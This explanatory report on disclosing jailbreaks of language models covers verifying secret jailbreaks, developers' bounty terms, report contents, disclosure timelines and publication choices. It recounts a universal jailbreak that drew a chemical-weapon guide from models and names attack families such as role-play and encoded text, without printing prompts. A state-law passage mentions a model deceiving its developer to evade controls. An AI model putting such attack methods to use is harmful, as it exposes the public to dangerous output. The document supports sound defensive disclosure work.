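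A researcher could confirm a secret jailbreak by demonstrating it to a trusted third party. The third party would choose 20 held-out requests at random and either watch the researcher send them to a named version of the model or receive the replies directly from the developer's API. If the jailbreak worked on at least 75% of requests, the chance of fewer than ten successes would be at most about 0.4%, so a result that low would be strong evidence against the claim. Confirming a good result would still require blind grading and a larger set of requests.

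Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt is less useful, because it would let the researcher prove later that the prompt existed in July, but not that it worked. The demonstration also reveals less than it might seem to, because the prompt is probably already in the developer's logs, among millions of other conversations.

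## Reporting a failure to developers and the public

In September 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak by accident. Barton-Cooper had written a prompt that made models generate examples of misbehaviour for safety research, and small changes turned it into an attack that worked on three of four leading models. This is the undisclosed jailbreak used in the 23-model test described earlier. In October Barton-Cooper emailed a report to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. According to AI Frontiers, the report included screenshots of extremely harmful responses, one of them a redacted step-by-step guide to building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

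Later Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better, so somebody at the company may have read and acted on the report. But Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing that, and so could not judge when it would be safe to publish.

### Whom to tell first

Testers should normally report a failure to the developer before making it public, because only the developer can fix a hosted model, and anyone can use a published prompt until the model is fixed. To do this, testers need a way to reach the right team on acceptable terms.

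In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and the developers' own terms mostly support this claim. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so both writers have a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

OpenAI's main route is its biology bounty, which became an ongoing private programme in July 2026. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For the GPT-5.5 round, the NDA covered all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems. It excludes jailbreaks from that bounty but may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix (OpenAI, 2026).

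Anthropic's disclosure rules are stricter for weapons jailbreaks than for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Its bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks requires an NDA that forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Its programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no NDA. Researchers in that programme may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention over Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risk.

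They don't mention one other route. Anthropic's terms for its ordinary security bounty, dated May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but ask anyone who finds one to email a dedicated address with enough detail to replicate it. This weakens their claim that a researcher outside the bounty has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, but doesn't refute it, because the terms don't make clear whether the bounty's legal protections cover those emails.

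| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | Application and NDA; universal jailbreaks only, with possible smaller awards for partial successes |
| OpenAI | Public safety bounty | Jailbreaks excluded, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Anthropic | Weapons bounty | Acceptance and NDA |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity programme for Fable 5 | Open to all, no NDA, no payment |
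| Anthropic | Email address for other jailbreaks | Outside the security bounty |
| Google | Feedback and legal forms inside its products | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for model safety | Outside the bounty |
| Meta | General feedback channels | Bounty covers only privacy and security flaws |

xAI gave the email address in a security contact file that expired in June 2026, so a tester should check that it still works. Meta accepts reports about its language models if they demonstrate a privacy or security problem, such as the extraction of training data. That limit is not new, since Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) already recorded it.

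Google deliberately excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company thinks a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content and wants users to report them inside the product. A report made there can include the model's name, the context and technical details, which an emailed screenshot may lack. This makes sense for an ordinary bad answer but works poorly for a universal jailbreak, because the forms are designed for reporting a particular reply and have no place to describe the method. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button, they got no acknowledgement, and the legal form included a warning that Google might take no action.

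Google's older rules also excluded cases in which an AI product did something potentially harmful that other tools could already do, such as answering a harmful question whose answer was online (Google, 2023). A tester whose report might be rejected on these grounds should include evidence that the help is hard to get elsewhere.

#### Deciding whether to sign

Testers who want to publish should settle whether they can before joining a private bounty, because an NDA may cover their findings indefinitely. They should ask in writing whether the NDA applies to jailbreaks found before joining, and whether it lets them report to governments or tell another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are unclear about telling other developers.

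The developers have a serious reason to want confidentiality. If a researcher posts a working weapons jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, other people can use it to collect dangerous answers, which they will still have after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix, which hides from the public how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them.

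Secrecy without payment could also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially for no money. Where programmes do pay, the amounts vary. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak when it opened an earlier programme in 2024, well below OpenAI's current $50,000. When a developer has no bounty, researchers can try 0DIN, a bounty run by Mozilla that accepts reports about many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails.

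### What to send

The developer needs enough information to reproduce the failure and decide how urgent it is. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need more than the model's name, because one model may have several versions and modes and reach users through a website, an API or another company's product. They also want the reporter's location, since the law varies by country. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

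A good report on a jailbreak therefore contains:

- the exact version, access path, settings, date and country;
- the full prompt and a few requests that reproduce the failure;
- the number of tries and successes, with the result for the same requests without the attack;
- other models on which the attack works, and those on which it failed;
- anyone else who already knows, and the date on which the tester intends to publish.

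The number of tries matters because a jailbreak that works once in fifty attempts can appear not to work when a developer tries it only twice. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends stating how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that publication plans are critical for deciding what to handle first, yet only two of the 12 systems include a question about them.

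Five or ten harmful requests will usually demonstrate the problem, and the tester should hold back the rest to check the developer's fix. Redacted extracts of the model's replies are enough for a first report, because the developer can generate full replies once it has the prompt.

If the only contact is a general inbox, the first message should describe the severity, ask for a secure way to send the prompt, and request confirmation by a certain day. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its security bounty within three business days, which is a reasonable standard for other companies. After a week without a reply, the tester can try a named member of the safety team, then an outside coordinator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they needed personal contacts, which most researchers don't have, to get findings noticed.

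Sexual material involving children needs different handling from other failures, because possessing or sending it may be a crime even when it is evidence. Few of the 12 reporting systems give any guidance on this. A tester who encounters such material should stop testing and contact the appropriate authority without attaching it.

### How long to wait

Software researchers faced much the same conflict between secrecy and publicity, and they settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to repair it, and the finder then publishes. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to act. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has managed this process since 1988. It receives reports, contacts every affected vendor, arranges the delay and publishes an advisory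 after the fix. Under the older norms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to restore, researchers typically waited a few months before publishing.

A tester can use the same procedure for a jailbreak, but several of its assumptions don't hold.

The biggest difference from a software bug is that a jailbreak may have no clean patch. A programmer can often fix a bug by correcting the faulty lines. A jailbreak may exploit something the model is supposed to do, such as follow formatting instructions or read encoded text, and the developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

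Both are partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique described in the Amazon report within weeks, but the fix also flagged more routine coding requests. Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for the possibility that a jailbreak has no near-term remedy.

If the tester promises to stay silent until the developer has fixed the problem, the results may never be published. It is better for the tester to commit to publishing the failure rate after a set period, say 60 days, and to keep the prompt private for as long as it still works.

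The tester also has to check the repair. This is harder than checking a software patch because repeated attempts to reproduce the problem may fail by chance or because the developer blocked only the original wording. The tester should make many attempts, including new requests and several rewordings, before describing the problem as fixed.

The developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards for every user at once, whereas users of ordinary software often take months to install a patch. When a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't change the copies people already have. Delaying disclosure won't make a jailbreak for those copies harmless, but keeping it secret also protects less, because attackers don't need the jailbreak.

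The tester also cannot assume that a secret jailbreak will remain unknown. Every technique in Barton-Cooper's prompt was already public, and Pliny the Liberator independently developed a similar attack soon afterwards. A long delay in disclosure can leave the public uninformed without keeping the method from attackers.

### When several developers are affected

When a software flaw affects several companies, it is usually because they use the same code. A jailbreak can work on models that have no code in common, so the tester has to try it on each model to find out which developers to notify. The tester should then notify all the affected developers on the same day, because a developer that hears early may reveal the method by publishing its fix while the others are still exposed.

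The tester can't rely on the first developer to pass the report on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but the public doesn't know how much they use it. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so a report shared only there would not reach the developers of several of the models that have done worst in published tests.

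#### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an open-source tool that lets a tester write one report for many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Later questions depend on the answers. The tester must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should get it. The tester chooses among these recipients or downloads the report and sends it privately.

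Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At release, their reporting tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so a tester who selects a developer in the tool should confirm that the report arrived.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC, one of the recipients, handles FLARE-AI reports in the same system it uses for software flaws. Its experts review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. This route is especially useful when a developer has ignored a tester, because a message from CERT/CC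 is harder to overlook than one from a stranger.

Jailbreaks may not fit that system well. A CVE entry normally lists which versions are vulnerable and what users should install. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, and the people most at risk from a weapons jailbreak may never have used the model.

#### A permanent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a separate organisation to handle these reports. It would check who the reporters are, grade each jailbreak against a rubric agreed with the developers, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited period of silence, reporters could publish with credit and receive a bounty. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Stanford researchers had earlier discussed piloting something similar, which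 Myers calls a Disclosure Coordination Center.

A clearinghouse would solve the problem of emailed reports going unanswered, and its statistics would let outsiders compare how quickly developers repair failures. But a central store of working jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and coordinates fixes could hardly do the same. Participating developers would also pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need protection against pressure to grade leniently.

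The hardest case would be a developer that doesn't respond. If four companies fix a jailbreak and a fifth does nothing, publishing the prompt would endanger people, while staying silent would reward the slowest company. The clearinghouse could publish the fifth company's failure without the prompt. Customers and governments would then know which model was still vulnerable, but so would attackers.

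Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks in case the record later helps someone prove negligence. This might explain why some reports go unanswered, but there is no direct evidence that it does. Ignoring a report is a poor legal strategy, because the sender still has a dated copy.

### What to publish

The public report should let readers judge the finding without enabling them to repeat it. To do this, FAR.AI produced two versions of its report. Timm and colleagues sent the unredacted version to leading AI companies before publication, partly to get factual corrections. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request it by giving their name, organisation and intended use. The public version gives the methods, success counts and grading errors but withholds details that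 would help someone rebuild the attacks. For example, one chart shows how much individual techniques raised success rates but identifies some of them only by number.

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13 and published before the end of the month, rather than waiting the few months customary for software. The short interval seems defensible because the public version contains no working prompts. The report would be more useful if it stated when each company received the findings and what each company fixed.

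This division would suit most reports:

| Item | Public version | Version for developers and vetted readers |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Version, access path, settings and dates | The same, with request logs |
| Requests | Number, subjects, how the tester wrote them, and a harmless or redacted example | Enough requests to reproduce the failure, with the rest held out |
| Attack | Family, whether static or adaptive, and effort needed | Full prompt and any follow-ups |
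| Results | Successes and attempts by subject, direct requests, harmless twins and uncertainty | The same, with the replies behind them |
| Grading | Definition of success and measured error rates | Individual verdicts |
| Disclosure | Dates, the developer's response, tests of the fix and any conflicts of interest | Full correspondence |

Whether to name the vulnerable model is the most difficult choice, because naming it may direct attackers to an easy target but also gives customers a reason to choose another model and the developer a reason to improve. The case for naming it is usually stronger when the developer has had time to act and the prompt stays private. The tester should be more careful about naming the techniques, because even if each is well known, listing the exact combination can show attackers how to reproduce the failure.

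Here is an invented example of a short public report:

> From March 2 to March 6, Example Lab tested Model X 2.1 through the developer's API at its default settings. One static role-play attack obtained harmful help on 58 of 72 held-out cybersecurity requests, with one try each (81%; 95% confidence interval 70% to 88%). Without the attack, the model answered one of the 72. Two people judged whether each reply gave specific help, without knowing whether the tester had used the attack. No expert checked the replies for accuracy. Example Lab did not test other subjects or the developer's app. The developer received the full prompt on March 9 and changed its filters on April 20. A week later, the original attack worked on three of the same 72 requests, but a reworded version worked on 20. Example Lab is withholding both prompts and all harmful replies. The developer checked this report for factual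 errors and did not pay for the work.

The report supports a clear conclusion about one system in one week. Including the result for the reworded version keeps readers from assuming the developer has solved the problem. If the developer disputes the severity, the report should include its response alongside the finding. Such disputes are likely, since Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but contest its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

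### The tester's legal position

Refusal testing can violate a developer's usage policy even when the tester has good intentions, because these policies usually prohibit asking for harmful output. Many companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, a protection known as a safe harbour, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research that follows its policy, but it alone decides what qualifies, and its programme excludes jailbreaks. Its terms also forbid researchers to exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it or to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Meta makes a similar promise for research behind a security report, if Meta decides that the researcher has complied with its terms.

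*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators as one of three obstacles to fixing AI flaws, along with a weak culture of reporting and too few channels for it. Longpre and colleagues also call safe harbours essential, but acknowledge that questions about researchers' liability remain open. To be useful for refusal testing, a safe harbour would have to cover harmful requests explicitly and rule out lawsuits. It would also have to protect the tester's account, because a ban can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit can.

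A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. It can't stop a prosecutor or another developer from acting, or make it legal to possess prohibited material. Testers should therefore get written permission where they can, use their own accounts, record their purpose before starting, keep as little harmful output as possible and take legal advice before testing weapons requests. They should never carry out a dangerous procedure to prove that a reply was accurate.

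#### State laws

New state laws on advanced AI do little to fill the gap, because their reporting duties mostly cover incidents and a jailbreak found in a test is normally only a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas a flaw may not have harmed anyone yet.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines these as:

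- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone misuses it fits none of these. If an attacker used the same jailbreak to cause a catastrophe, the developer would have to report the harm.

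From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An unexploited jailbreak probably won't trigger that duty. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety framework could reasonably ask how it handled outside reports, so the auditor may eventually read a tester's dated record of an unanswered email.
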